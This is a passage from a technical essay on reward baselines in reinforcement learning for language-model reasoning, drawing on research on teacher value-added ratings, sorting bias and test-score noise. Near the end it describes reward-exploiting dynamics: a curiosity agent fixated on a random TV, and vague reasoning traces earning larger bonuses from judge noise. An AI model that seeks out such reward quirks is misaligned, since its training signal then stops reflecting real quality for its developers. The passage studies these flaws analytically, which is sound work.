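Hatamizadeh and colleagues' experiments with different decay rates fit this account. Average scores were 38.82 at a decay of 0.99, 39.21 at 0.995, 39.54 at 0.999 and 39.20 at 0.9995. They interpret this as a peak at 0.999. But if the program follows the published formula, the decay cannot affect training, so the 0.72-point spread probably comes from random differences between runs.

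The no-think term still makes the reward easier to read as a measure of gain. A reward of +0.69 means that the true token was twice as likely after the thought as it was for the copy, whereas a log-probability of −0.92 means little by itself. Averaged over text, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Including the term also shows whether thinking helped at all. In the table, when the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.9, all four thoughts do worse than not thinking, yet training still reinforces the best two.

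*CoRPO* (2025) raises a similar concern about the group mean, which compares a response with others from the same model rather than with an absolute standard of correctness. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reply that moving probability from very harmful thoughts to less harmful ones still raises the expected reward. This is true, but a developer who wants to know whether thinking is worthwhile has to look at the rewards as well as the advantages.

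The lag makes that measure less precise because the thinking model has had more training than its copy. The reward can therefore rise because the model has become better at predicting text in general. Scoring the current model with and without the thought would isolate the effect of thinking. This change would not disturb training, since the term cancels.

A baseline like this can affect training if the program changes the reward after subtracting the baseline. *RLPR* (2025) subtracts the probability of a reference answer without reasoning from its probability with reasoning, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. With the probabilities in the table and a baseline of 0.2, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Raising the baseline to 0.5 would change them to 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, so the third thought would no longer get a higher reward than the first two. Taking the positive part in the checklist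 reward creates the same kind of cut-off.

*LoopRPT* (2026) adapts the slowly updated copy to models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of written thoughts. It also uses the copy's uncertainty to set the size of a penalty, so the copy may also affect training through that penalty.

### How well RLP worked

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on one billion tokens of general text. Its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.32 to 36.03. Continued pretraining on the same text, which trains the model to predict the next token, raised the average to 30.85.

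These averages are wrong because the researchers added five mathematics scores and divided by six. The mistake affects all three models, so correcting it changes the gaps only slightly.

| | Original model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average, as reported | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| Overall average, corrected | 31.9 | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics, corrected | 29.2 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
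| Science | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |

RLP's advantage over continued pretraining comes mostly from science. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, continued pretraining lowered the score from 50.1 to 42.0, while RLP raised it to 56.1. In mathematics, the two methods were about one point apart.

Both methods used the same text in that comparison, but RLP used more computing because it also has to write thoughts. In a compute-matched test, RLP used 170 million tokens of a reasoning dataset and continued pretraining used six billion. RLP averaged 43.36 and continued pretraining 38.04. The researchers counted writing a token as the same amount of computing as training on one, although it takes only about a third as much. This overstated RLP's computing, so extra computing does not explain its lead. However, each RLP training step took about 2.25 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

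Some of the gain disappears after further training. The researchers gave all three versions of the small model the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reported averages were then 42.51 with RLP, 39.90 with continued pretraining and 39.34 with neither. With a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, RLP's lead fell from 18.5 points before this later training to 2.8 points after it. Later training could apparently also teach the larger model much of what RLP taught it.

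These results are good evidence for rewarding thoughts that help predict real text, but they are no evidence that the lagged copy helps, because the method would have produced the same updates without it.

The next token is also an imperfect test of reasoning. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) points out that a text can have many valid continuations. In one of Hatamizadeh and colleagues' examples, a news story about a school ornament competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will", and the model's thought predicts a detail such as what the classes receive. That thought could make "receive" more likely, but the article might continue with "be" or "each", and the thought could then lose reward even though its prediction was reasonable.

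### Which baseline to use

The right baseline depends on what a developer wants the subtraction to do.

| Aim | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| Reduce noise without changing the goal | A prompt baseline, such as the mean reward of other responses to the same prompt |
| Reward reasoning less when the answer already earns a high reward | A response baseline, such as the one in the checklist reward |
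| Measure whether reasoning helps | The current model's score on the same prompt without reasoning |
| Measure progress during training | A history baseline from a frozen copy |
| Withhold reward unless reasoning beats not reasoning | The score without reasoning, with negative differences set to zero |

The group mean is the simplest baseline for reducing noise when a developer can generate many responses per prompt. A critic or a predictor like the one Choi and colleagues built makes more sense when each response takes a lot of compute, provided it uses nothing from the response being scored.

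With a response baseline, the total reward may be only a different weighting of the two scores. Writing it out before training helps check for this.

A history baseline needs more care when the model can influence it during training, as with rewards for improving on a first attempt. Using a frozen copy of the model for the baseline prevents this influence and keeps the reference point the same throughout training.

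Developers can also calculate the advantages for one batch with and without the baseline to test whether it affects training. For RLP as published, the two sets would be identical.

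## When tasks are not assigned at random

When assigning pupils to teachers, principals may consider a pupil's ability and personality, a parent's request or a teacher's speciality. Sorting bias is hard to avoid because a value-added model has no direct record of most of these factors. The checklist reward has a related problem because it uses one ratio to predict reasoning scores for every kind of prompt.

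### Two equally good teachers

Suppose half of the pupils who scored 50 last year are improving and would score 53 this year with an average teacher, while the other half are slipping and would score 47. The model uses only last year's score, so it predicts 50 for all of them. Two teachers each raise scores by 2 points more than an average teacher would, but the principal gives one of them all the improving pupils.

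| | First teacher | Second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Improving | Slipping |
| Last year's average score | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted score | 50 | 50 |
| Score with an average teacher | 53 | 47 |
| Actual score | 55 | 49 |
| Value-added rating | +5 | −1 |
| True effect | +2 | +2 |

If the principal had mixed the pupils evenly, both classes would have averaged 52 and both teachers would have been rated +2. Larger classes would not fix the ratings, because the error is the same for every pupil in a class. More years of data would help only if the assignments changed, and a teacher who is thought to work well with hyperactive pupils may get them every year.

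Adding scores from two years ago would help, since the improving pupils presumably scored lower then, but it would not account for a change that earlier scores do not reflect, such as a new tutor. Jacobs and Wallach describe a model in EVAAS, a commercial system that many American districts use. The model excludes such influences by assuming that a pupil's score depends only on current and past teachers.

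### Testing with future teachers

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. Rothstein (2008), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, used this fact to test three common types of value-added model on data from North Carolina. All three failed because they estimated large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' fourth-grade gains. Schools must therefore have grouped pupils in ways related to those gains.

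A model can fail this test and still rate teachers correctly. Suppose a group of pupils all scored 50 in third grade, but by the end of fourth grade half score 56 and half score 48. For fifth grade, the principal assigns the first half to teacher P and the second half to teacher Q. P's pupils gained 8 points more in fourth grade than Q's, before P taught them. But a model that controls for fourth-grade scores compares P's pupils with others in the district who also scored 56, so this sorting does not distort P's rating. It would do so only if the principal also considered something that affects fifth-grade scores but is not reflected in fourth-grade scores.

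The economists Dan Goldhaber and Duncan Chaplin examined whether failing the test implies bias. Rothstein acknowledged that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for bias. He also found that adding scores from two years earlier did not significantly change the ratings. The remaining concern was sorting on characteristics that no data set records.

### Random assignment

Assigning classes to teachers by lottery removes all sorting, recorded or not. Kane and Staiger (2008) did this in Los Angeles for *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*. According to NCTQ, principals let them randomly assign classrooms within 78 pairs of teachers. They rated the teachers on earlier years' data and checked whether the ratings predicted pupils' scores after the lottery. Ratings that controlled for pupils' earlier scores gave unbiased predictions. Adding the average characteristics of each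 class made the predictions more accurate.

The Measures of Effective Teaching project used the same approach in *Validating Measures of Effective Teaching Using Random Assignment* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013). Its results also suggested little bias, but neither experiment gave precise estimates.

Economists express the result of such a test as a coefficient, $\lambda$. If one teacher is rated a point higher than another, randomly assigned pupils score on average $\lambda$ points higher with the higher-rated teacher. Forecast bias is $1 - \lambda$. In these experiments the standard error of $\lambda$ was about 0.2 or more, so even an estimate of 1 would have been compatible with values from about 0.6 to 1.4. Rothstein's simulations had already put the plausible range at 0.6 to 1.

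### Testing with teachers who move

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) obtained much more precise estimates by studying staff changes in New York City, with data on more than 2.5 million pupils and 18 million tests.

Suppose a grade has four classes of equal size, and an average teacher replaces one rated 0.2 standard deviations above average. The mean rating of the grade's teachers falls by 0.05 standard deviations. If the ratings are right, the next cohort's mean score should fall by the same amount. This comparison uses the whole grade, so it does not matter which pupils the principal gives to which teacher. It does assume that the grade's intake does not change along with its staff. To avoid using the same test results in both the ratings and the change in scores, the researchers calculated each rating without data from the two years they were comparing.

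The estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.974, a forecast bias of 2.6 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the bias reached 9.1 percent. The test was also repeated with less information in the prediction.

| Information used to predict pupils' scores | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Full set: earlier scores and background of pupil, class and school | 2.6% |
| Earlier scores of pupil, class and school | 3.8% |
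| Pupil's earlier scores in mathematics and English | 4.8% |
| Pupil's earlier scores in the same subject | 10.2% |
| Full set without any earlier scores | 45.4% |
| Year and grade only | Nearly 66% |

A pupil's own earlier scores removed most of the bias. A long list of background characteristics was a poor substitute for them.

In a published comment, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein (2017) repeated the analysis in North Carolina and obtained a similar coefficient, 1.03. But a one-point rise in the mean rating of a grade's teachers was also associated with a 0.144-point rise in pupils' scores from the year before, which suggested that the mix of pupils was changing along with the teachers. Measuring pupils' gains instead of their final scores lowered the coefficient to 0.889.

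Rothstein also objected to excluding teachers who had too little data for a rating, about 16 percent of observations in New York. Including them and assuming they were average gave coefficients of 0.877 in New York and 0.936 in North Carolina. Rothstein's preferred estimates, which address both problems, are around 0.85.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argued in reply that assuming unrated teachers are average creates its own errors, because teachers in the same school and grade tend to resemble each other. In the New York schools where every teacher had a rating, they had originally found a coefficient of 0.99.

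They also argued that last year's scores are a poor test, because the ratings come from past scores. For example, if a teacher moves from fourth to fifth grade in the same school, a fourth-grade class that scored well by chance raises both the teacher's rating and the earlier scores of the incoming fifth-graders. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the relation between ratings and earlier scores in New York fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, while the main result hardly changed.

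This explanation does not cover everything Rothstein found. In North Carolina, staff changes were also correlated with changes in scores predicted only from student characteristics such as poverty and ethnicity, which a lucky class cannot affect. Chetty and colleagues answered that adjusting for these characteristics lowered the coefficient by only 3.5 percentage points, and that similar tests using parents' income and other family data found no such correlation in New York.

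### What the two sides agree on

Chetty and colleagues point out that, even on Rothstein's figures, at least 86 percent of the differences in ratings reflect real effects on test scores, which is fairly close to their own estimate of about 96 percent. The two sides still disagree about whether the gap comes from sorting or from the method of testing for it.

Nor do they agree on what forecast bias implies for individual teachers. Let $\mu$ be a teacher's true effect and $b$ the lasting error that sorting adds to the rating. Leaving random noise aside,

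$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{Cov}(\mu, b)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\mu, b)}$$

Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and sorting errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two are unrelated, $\lambda$ is 4/5, so forecast bias is 20 percent. If principals tend to give improving pupils to weaker teachers, the covariance is negative. At a covariance of −1, $\lambda$ is 1 and forecast bias disappears, even though the sorting errors in individual ratings are as large as before.

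Rothstein estimates that the variance of sorting errors is 10 to 35 percent of the variance of true effects, depending on this covariance. The errors would then have a standard deviation about 0.3 to 0.6 times that of the true effects, which could make ratings seriously wrong for teachers with unusual classes. Chetty and colleagues reply that researchers cannot use staff changes to measure errors in individual ratings, which could be even larger than Rothstein's estimate, and should measure them directly instead.

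A school district needs only the forecast bias to estimate how much pupils would gain from keeping highly rated teachers. A training program rewards each response for its own surplus, so it is more like a district that rewards each teacher separately. A baseline that is right on average across all prompts can therefore still lead the program to reward the wrong responses to particular kinds of prompt.

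### One ratio for every prompt

Liu and colleagues applied the same ratio, $\alpha$, to prompts from four datasets: crowd-sourced instructions, conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, public comparisons of chatbots, and instructions whose answers GPT-4 compared. The usual ratio between the two scores probably differs a great deal across these datasets.

One reason is that GPT-4o writes a separate checklist for each prompt, so a high mark may be easy to earn on one and hard on another. Reward models have a further problem, because their training gives meaning only to differences between scores for the same prompt. A score of 40 for a puzzle need not mean the same as a score of 40 for a piece of advice, but multiplying both by a common $\alpha$ treats them as comparable.

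Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the model samples four responses to each of two prompts, a request for advice and a word puzzle. All the answers to the advice prompt have an outcome reward of 0.5, and all the answers to the word puzzle have 0.8.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice: baseline 0.30** | | | | |
| Process reward | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Positive part of surplus | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
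| Advantage | −1.26 | −0.63 | +0.63 | +1.26 |
| **Puzzle: baseline 0.48** | | | | |
| Process reward | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Positive part of surplus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Advantage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every advice response earns a surplus but no puzzle response does, so the process reward has no effect on the puzzle, even though the reasoning there varies more. The judge's marks must average above 7.2 for an advice trace to earn anything, and above 7.92, or nearly "good" on every item, for a puzzle trace.

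If half the prompts asked for advice and half were puzzles, the program would arrive at an $\alpha$ of 0.6. The ratio of process to outcome reward averages 0.90 for the advice responses and 0.31 for the puzzle responses, and the midpoint, 0.61, doesn't describe either kind of prompt well.

The puzzle's higher outcome reward may reflect only the reward model's scale, rather than better answers. Even if the answers are good, a developer may still want to improve the weak reasoning behind them. Both points weaken the defense that the result is acceptable because a second score matters less when answers are good.

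The puzzle's treatment also depends on the prompts that the program scored just before it. If the program scores all eight responses to one prompt and then moves to the next, ten puzzles in a row would lower $\alpha$ from 0.60 to about 0.44. The puzzle baseline would fall to 0.35, and the fourth trace would start to earn a surplus even though its reasoning was no better than before.

### What comparison within a prompt repairs

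A reasoning habit is in some ways like a teacher whose pupils are the prompts on which the model uses it. A model might list considerations when someone asks for advice and work backwards from the constraints when it solves a puzzle. In the example, listing would receive an average surplus of 0.15 and working backwards would receive none, even if both habits suited their tasks equally well. A program that compared responses across the whole batch would reinforce listing partly because of the prompts on which the model used it.

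Group-relative advantages prevent most of this by comparing only responses to the same prompt. Suppose the right ratio for a prompt is $\alpha_p$, but the program uses $\alpha$. If negative values are kept, the error in the surplus of response $i$ is

$$(\alpha_p - \alpha)\,o_i = (\alpha_p - \alpha)\,\bar{o} + (\alpha_p - \alpha)(o_i - \bar{o})$$

where $o_i$ is the response's outcome reward and $\bar{o}$ is the group's mean. The first term on the right is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. The second term is usually small. If the right ratio is 0.9, the program uses 0.6 and an answer scores 0.05 above its group's mean, the error is 0.015. After weighting, this changes the total reward by 0.00075, compared with 0.045 from the difference in the outcome reward itself.

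Value-added models use class averages for a similar purpose, because much of the sorting happens at the level of the class. Deeb (2021), in *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions*, found that sorting on earlier scores among North Carolina third-graders was five times as large between classes as between individual pupils. A class average controls only for characteristics in the data, whereas comparing responses to the same prompt removes everything they share, measured or not. This comparison also removes credit that the model may deserve, because if the reasoning in all eight responses is unusually good, none of them gains an advantage from it.

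The repair fails when the program replaces negative surpluses with zero, because it does this before calculating the group's mean. In the puzzle, the four surpluses would have been −0.38, −0.28, −0.18 and −0.08, giving advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. The program sets all four surpluses to zero, so the advantages are all zero too.

Comparing responses to the same prompt also cannot correct for differences between them that the outcome reward does not predict. Suppose two responses to the advice prompt reason equally well, but one restates each consideration in a tidy list, and the judge gives it half a mark more on average. Its process reward is then 0.125 higher. Both responses have the same outcome reward and therefore the same baseline, so its surplus is also 0.125 higher, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The improving pupils in the first example likewise had an advantage that did not show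 in last year's score.

### Finer baselines

The simplest way to restore the process reward for the puzzle is to keep negative surpluses. Errors shared by all responses to a prompt then cancel, and the program needs no extra data. But the total reward is then a plain weighted sum, so the developer might as well drop the baseline. The other remedies matter to developers who want to keep the positive part and reward only reasoning that is better than expected.

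**A ratio for each task type.** With separate ratios of 0.90 for advice and 0.31 for puzzles, the baselines would be 0.45 and 0.25, and the two best traces for each prompt would have a surplus. This requires a task label for every prompt. The source dataset's name is already available but may be a poor guide, since people ask public chatbots for both essays and puzzles. A language model could instead classify all 13,827 training prompts once, before training starts.

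Rare types would be hard to handle. A type that makes up 1 percent of the prompts would appear about once in each batch of 128 and supply about ten responses. At the decay rate that Liu and colleagues use, the weight of older responses in its ratio would take about seven batches to halve, and one pass through the data lasts only 108 batches.

A regression can give each type its own starting level and also adjust for covariates such as prompt length or the number of checklist items. The 1,024 responses in each batch come from only 128 prompts, so the regression has only 128 cases from which to estimate the effect of a prompt's features. Combining several batches gives more cases but includes responses from older versions of the model.

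The developer must also decide whether to adjust for features of the response. Adjusting for the length of the trace would stop the model from earning a surplus merely by writing more, but it would also reduce the reward for useful reasoning that needs more words. Controls can similarly absorb part of the effect of teaching, so Chetty and colleagues estimated the effect of each control from differences among pupils of the same teacher. The developer could likewise estimate the slope on the outcome reward from differences among responses to the same prompt, pooled over many prompts. The precaution made little difference in New York, where ratings calculated without it had a correlation of 0.979 with the originals.

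In New York, pupils' earlier scores were much more useful than their background. The closest equivalent for a prompt is the process reward the model earned on it before training. This would capture how generous the checklist is and how hard the prompt is for this model, without anyone naming the relevant features. Sampling and judging eight responses to every prompt would take 110,616 extra traces, as many as one full pass of training. Sampling two per prompt would take only 27,654 but give a noisier estimate.

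**A separate line for each prompt.** Fitting both a level and a slope to the eight responses for one prompt would be far too imprecise. Suppose outcome rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, and process rewards vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the slope is then

$$\frac{0.15}{0.05\sqrt{8}} \approx 1.06$$

which is larger than any plausible slope. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 900 responses per prompt.

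A workable compromise is to estimate one slope, $\beta$, from many prompts and take only the level from each group:

$$r^{\text{sur}}_i = \big[(c_i - \bar{c}) - \beta\,(o_i - \bar{o})\big]_+$$

Here $c_i$ is the response's process reward and $\bar{c}$ is the group's mean. For the two prompts in the example, this gives the same surpluses as separate ratios, because the answers tie and each baseline equals the mean process reward. It would also work for prompts that fit no obvious type. But some response earns a bonus in nearly every group, even when all the reasoning is poor.

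| Remedy | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep negative surpluses | None beyond the usual batch | Becomes a plain weighted sum |
| Ratio for each task type | A label for every prompt | Prompts of one type still differ |
| Regression with covariates | Features and scores from many prompts | Depends on choosing the right features |
| Earlier scores on the same prompt | Up to 110,616 extra traces | Becomes outdated as the model improves |
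| Separate line for each prompt | About 900 responses per prompt | Too expensive |
| Group mean with a shared slope | The eight responses already sampled | Pays a bonus even when all traces are poor |

For a developer who samples eight responses per prompt, the group mean with a shared slope seems the best of these, since it needs no labels or extra sampling. The tidy list would still get its bonus, though. Preventing that would take a covariate for the style of the trace, or a judge that ignores style.

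## Noise and regression to the mean

Even a baseline that suits every prompt leaves errors in the surplus, because the judge model's marks and the reward model's scores both contain noise that varies from one response to the next.

Noise makes extreme scores misleading. Suppose a district has 100 schools. Half teach well enough to score 2 points above average, and the other half score 2 points below. Luck on test day adds or removes another 2 points with equal probability.

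| | Schools | Score this year | Expected score next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good teaching, good luck | 25 | +4 | +2 |
| Good teaching, bad luck | 25 | 0 | +2 |
| Weak teaching, good luck | 25 | 0 | −2 |
| Weak teaching, bad luck | 25 | −4 | −2 |

The top 25 schools fall from +4 to an average of +2, and the bottom 25 rise from −4 to an average of −2, although no school has changed. Luck accounts for half the variance in these scores, so their reliability is 0.5, and an extreme group will on average be half as far from the mean when measured again. If the reliability were 0.8, it would be four fifths as far.

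If the district gave extra money to the bottom 25 schools, they would gain 2 points even if the money did nothing. Chile's 900 Schools Program gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below certain cut-offs. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores*, showed that conventional evaluations had overstated the program's effect because they counted this kind of rebound as part of it. They compared schools just below a cut-off with schools just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. Both groups had been about equally unlucky and should have rebounded equally, so any further difference was probably the program's effect. They concluded that the program did raise scores, but by much less than most people believed.

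### How much of a school's score lasts

In *Volatility in School Test Scores*, Kane and Staiger (2002) used test results from nearly 300,000 elementary pupils in North Carolina to measure the role of luck in school scores. The average American elementary school has only 68 pupils per grade, so a few unusual children can shift a grade's average. For a school of about that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for its average score ran from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools.

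They separated luck from lasting change by comparing the change in a school's score one year with the change the next. A lucky year raises the first change and lowers the second by the same amount. If every change were luck, the two would have a correlation of −0.5, and if every change lasted, the correlation would be 0. Multiplying the actual correlation by −2 therefore gives the share of the variance in yearly changes that is temporary. In a companion article, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002), they reported a correlation of −0.37 for fourth-grade mathematics, so 74 percent of the variance was temporary.

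The table gives their estimates of the temporary share for three measures. A gain measures the same pupils' progress from third to fourth grade, while a yearly change compares this year's fourth-graders with last year's.

| Share of variance that is temporary | Smallest fifth of schools | Middle fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pupils per grade | 28 | 56 | 104 |
| Average score | 20% | 14% | 9% |
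| Average gain | 58% | 49% | 29% |
| Yearly change in average score | 79% | 73% | 73% |

Gains are the closest of the three to a surplus, because they subtract an earlier score. Kane and Staiger compare looking for real differences in gains or changes to "searching for a smaller needle in a bigger haystack." In reading, the variance between schools was one fifth as large for gains as for scores, because subtracting pupils' earlier results removed most of the real differences. But the variance due to luck in which pupils enrolled was still two fifths as large, so its share of the total doubled.

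Prizes based on such measures rarely went to the same schools twice. North Carolina honored the 25 schools with the largest gains each year. Over four years it gave 101 of these awards to 90 different schools, and only one school won three times. The smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times as likely to win at least once as the largest tenth, although their average gains did not differ significantly. Small schools were also overrepresented among those the state singled out for very low scores.

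Noise makes a school more likely to reach a target above its expected score and more likely to miss one below it. California gave awards to schools that met a growth target overall and for each large ethnic or low-income group. Most schools exceeded the target, so the noisier scores of small groups mainly created extra chances to fail. Kane and Staiger found that among the smallest schools, the most diverse were little more than half as likely to win an award as the most homogeneous, even though their scores had risen slightly more.

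### Teacher ratings from year to year

Teachers have fewer pupils than schools do, so their ratings should be noisier still. *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) covers mathematics teachers in five large Florida school districts, excluding anyone with fewer than 15 tested pupils in a year. The correlation between a teacher's value-added in one year and the next was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. Noise in pupils' scores accounted for 30 to 60 percent of the variance in ratings.

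Among elementary teachers, only about half of the remaining variance came from lasting differences between teachers. The other half changed from year to year, perhaps because of a disruptive pupil or a class that suited the teacher well. Experience, degrees and training explained less than 1 percent of these changes.

With a year-to-year correlation of 0.3, only about 32 percent of the teachers in the bottom fifth would stay there the next year, and 10 percent would be in the top fifth. With a correlation of 0.7, 56 percent would stay and 1 percent would reach the top. Averaging two years of ratings halves the variance that does not last. If 30 percent of the variance in a single year's ratings is permanent, averaging raises that share to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or 46 percent.

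School ratings in Luxembourg were similarly unstable. *Value-added scores show limited stability over time in primary school* (Emslander, Levy and colleagues, 2022) compared the value-added scores of 151 schools in 2017 and 2019. The correlations between the two years were 0.34 for mathematics and 0.37 for language, and only 34 to 38 percent of the schools had stable scores.

A rating can vary widely between teachers even when it contains no signal. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) used common value-added models to estimate how much New York teachers affected their pupils' height. For fourth-graders, the teacher "effects" on height had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English. Schools did not appear to sort pupils by height. Teachers' estimated effects on height had close to zero correlation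 across years, unlike their effects on achievement.

A developer could test the reliability of the surplus by scoring a sample of responses twice, using a different judge model and reward model each time. The correlation between the two sets of surpluses would estimate their reliability if the models' errors were independent. Liu and colleagues compare judges but do not report this correlation, and judges that give consistent marks may still produce inconsistent surpluses.

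A stable rating can also be inaccurate. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that rating teachers by their classes' raw average scores would give very stable ratings, because teachers tend to get similar pupils every year. If a judge model always gives tidy lists higher scores, that tendency likewise counts as signal in any estimate of reliability.

### Why a surplus is noisier than its score

Let $P$ be the process score and $O$ the outcome score, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation is $r$, the least-squares prediction of $P$ from $O$ is $rO$. The surplus before taking the positive part is $P - rO$, which has variance $1 - r^2$.

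Suppose the two scores have reliabilities $R_P$ and $R_O$ and independent errors. The process score then contributes an error variance of $1 - R_P$, and the subtracted prediction adds $r^2(1 - R_O)$. The reliability of the surplus is therefore

$$R_{\text{sur}} = 1 - \frac{(1 - R_P) + r^2(1 - R_O)}{1 - r^2}$$

As the correlation rises, the subtraction removes more of the signal in the process score but none of its noise, and adds more noise from the outcome score.

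The table assumes both scores have a reliability of 0.80. It divides the signal into quality specific to the reasoning, which the surplus is meant to capture, and overlap with the true quality of the answer, which the subtraction was supposed to remove.

| Correlation between the scores | Specific to the reasoning | Remaining overlap | Noise | Reliability of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
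| 0.30 | 76% | 0.5% | 24% | 0.76 |
| 0.48 | 67% | 1.5% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 0.65 | 47% | 4% | 49% | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.09 |

Subtraction is least reliable when the two scores are most highly correlated, which is also when double counting is worst. At a correlation of 0.48, close to those Liu and colleagues measured, about a third of the surplus is noise. At 0.80, almost all of it is. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.80 cannot have a correlation above 0.80 unless their errors are related, so in the last row the true qualities are identical and the surplus contains nothing specific to the reasoning.

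The surplus's reliability also depends heavily on the reliability of the scores. If both scores had a reliability of 0.60 instead of 0.80, and their correlation were 0.48, the surplus would have a reliability of only 0.36. If the two scorers shared some errors, the subtraction would cancel part of them, and the surplus would be less noisy than the formula implies.

Training compares responses to the same prompt, which usually differ less than responses to different prompts. Suppose the process score has a reliability of 0.80 across the whole data set, but half of the real variance is between prompts. Within a prompt, the signal variance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the noise variance stays at 0.2, so the reliability is 0.67. Reliability measured on a mixture of prompts would therefore overstate how reliably the judge compares responses to the same prompt.

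Training also favors extreme scores, so regression to the mean applies. If surpluses are normally distributed, the highest of eight averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a reliability of 0.68, that response's surplus would average only 0.97 standard deviations above the mean if new scorers marked it. The program also rewards the other 0.45, which was luck. Over many responses, this luck mostly averages out as long as it does not favor any particular kind of reasoning.

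### What noise does to the baseline

Noise in the outcome score also flattens the baseline, an effect statisticians call attenuation. When the correlation is 0.48 and both reliabilities are 0.80, the line relating the true qualities has a slope of 0.48/0.80, or 0.60, but a regression on the noisy scores gives a slope of 0.48. The fitted line is flatter because the answers with the highest scores were lucky on average, so the reasoning behind them is worse than we would expect from their scores.

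The regression therefore subtracts too little. The surplus still contains 0.12 times the true quality of the answer, which is a fifth of the original overlap. With an outcome reliability of 0.50, half of the overlap would remain. A simple check would not reveal the problem, because the surplus is uncorrelated with the measured outcome score.

The running ratio in the checklist reward has the opposite problem, because noise in the outcome reward raises the ratio on average and makes the program subtract slightly too much. Suppose a response has a process reward of 0.25 and its answer deserves an outcome reward of 0.50, so the correct ratio is 0.50. If the reward model gives the answer either 0.40 or 0.60 with equal probability, the ratio is either 0.625 or 0.417, and the average is 0.521. Low scores raise the ratio more than high scores reduce it. Replacing the ratio with a regression would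 remove this error but introduce attenuation.

### The bonus for noise

If a trace's true surplus is zero and the judge's errors are symmetrical, its measured surplus is positive about half the time and averages zero. Taking the positive part keeps only the positive errors, so for normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ the average becomes

$$E[\max(\varepsilon, 0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

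The checklist reward takes the positive part twice, once when converting the marks and again after subtracting the baseline. This limits the effect of noisy low marks, as Liu and colleagues intended, but noisy high marks then raise the average bonus with nothing to offset them.

The noise could easily be large enough to matter. If the judge's mark for each of five checklist items has an independent error of 1 point, the average mark has an error of 0.45 points, or 0.11 on the scale of the process reward. If one overall impression causes the same error in all five marks, the errors don't average out, and the process reward has an error of 0.25.

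Equal noise in every trace would do little harm, because training compares each response with its group. But some ways of reasoning may be harder to mark consistently than others. For example, a judge might give steady marks to a trace that works through each consideration but erratic marks to one that mentions them vaguely.

| | Clear trace | Vague trace |
|---|---|---|
| True surplus | 0.00 | −0.05 |
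| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average surplus, negatives kept | 0.000 | −0.050 |
| Average surplus, positive part only | 0.020 | 0.038 |

The vague trace has worse reasoning but earns nearly twice the bonus on average. Small schools similarly won most of North Carolina's top awards, but they also risked being singled out for low scores, whereas the checklist reward does not penalize low scores.

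Rewards for curiosity have a well-known failure of this kind. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) trained agents with a reward for failing to predict what they would see next, which encourages them to explore. When a maze contained a television that the agent could switch to random images, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly. The random images never became predictable, so watching them kept earning a reward. A surplus is also a prediction error, but its noise would average zero if the program kept negative values, whereas a curiosity reward counts errors in either direction as positive.

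The checklist reward should favor noise much less. Multiplying by 0.05 reduces the vague trace's advantage to about 0.0009, equivalent to less than a tenth of a point of raw answer score. The bonus matters more when answers tie, but dividing by the standard deviation then limits the effect of a few very lucky marks. If the two traces were the only responses in a tied group, only their order would matter. The clear trace would win 36 percent of the time and the vague one 32 percent, and they would tie at zero the rest of the time.

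Noise can restore some of the training signal that the cut-off removes. Without noise, traces with true surpluses of −0.10 and −0.20 both earn nothing, so training cannot distinguish them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, they earn 0.023 and 0.006 on average, so training favors the better one.

### Reducing the noise and correcting for it

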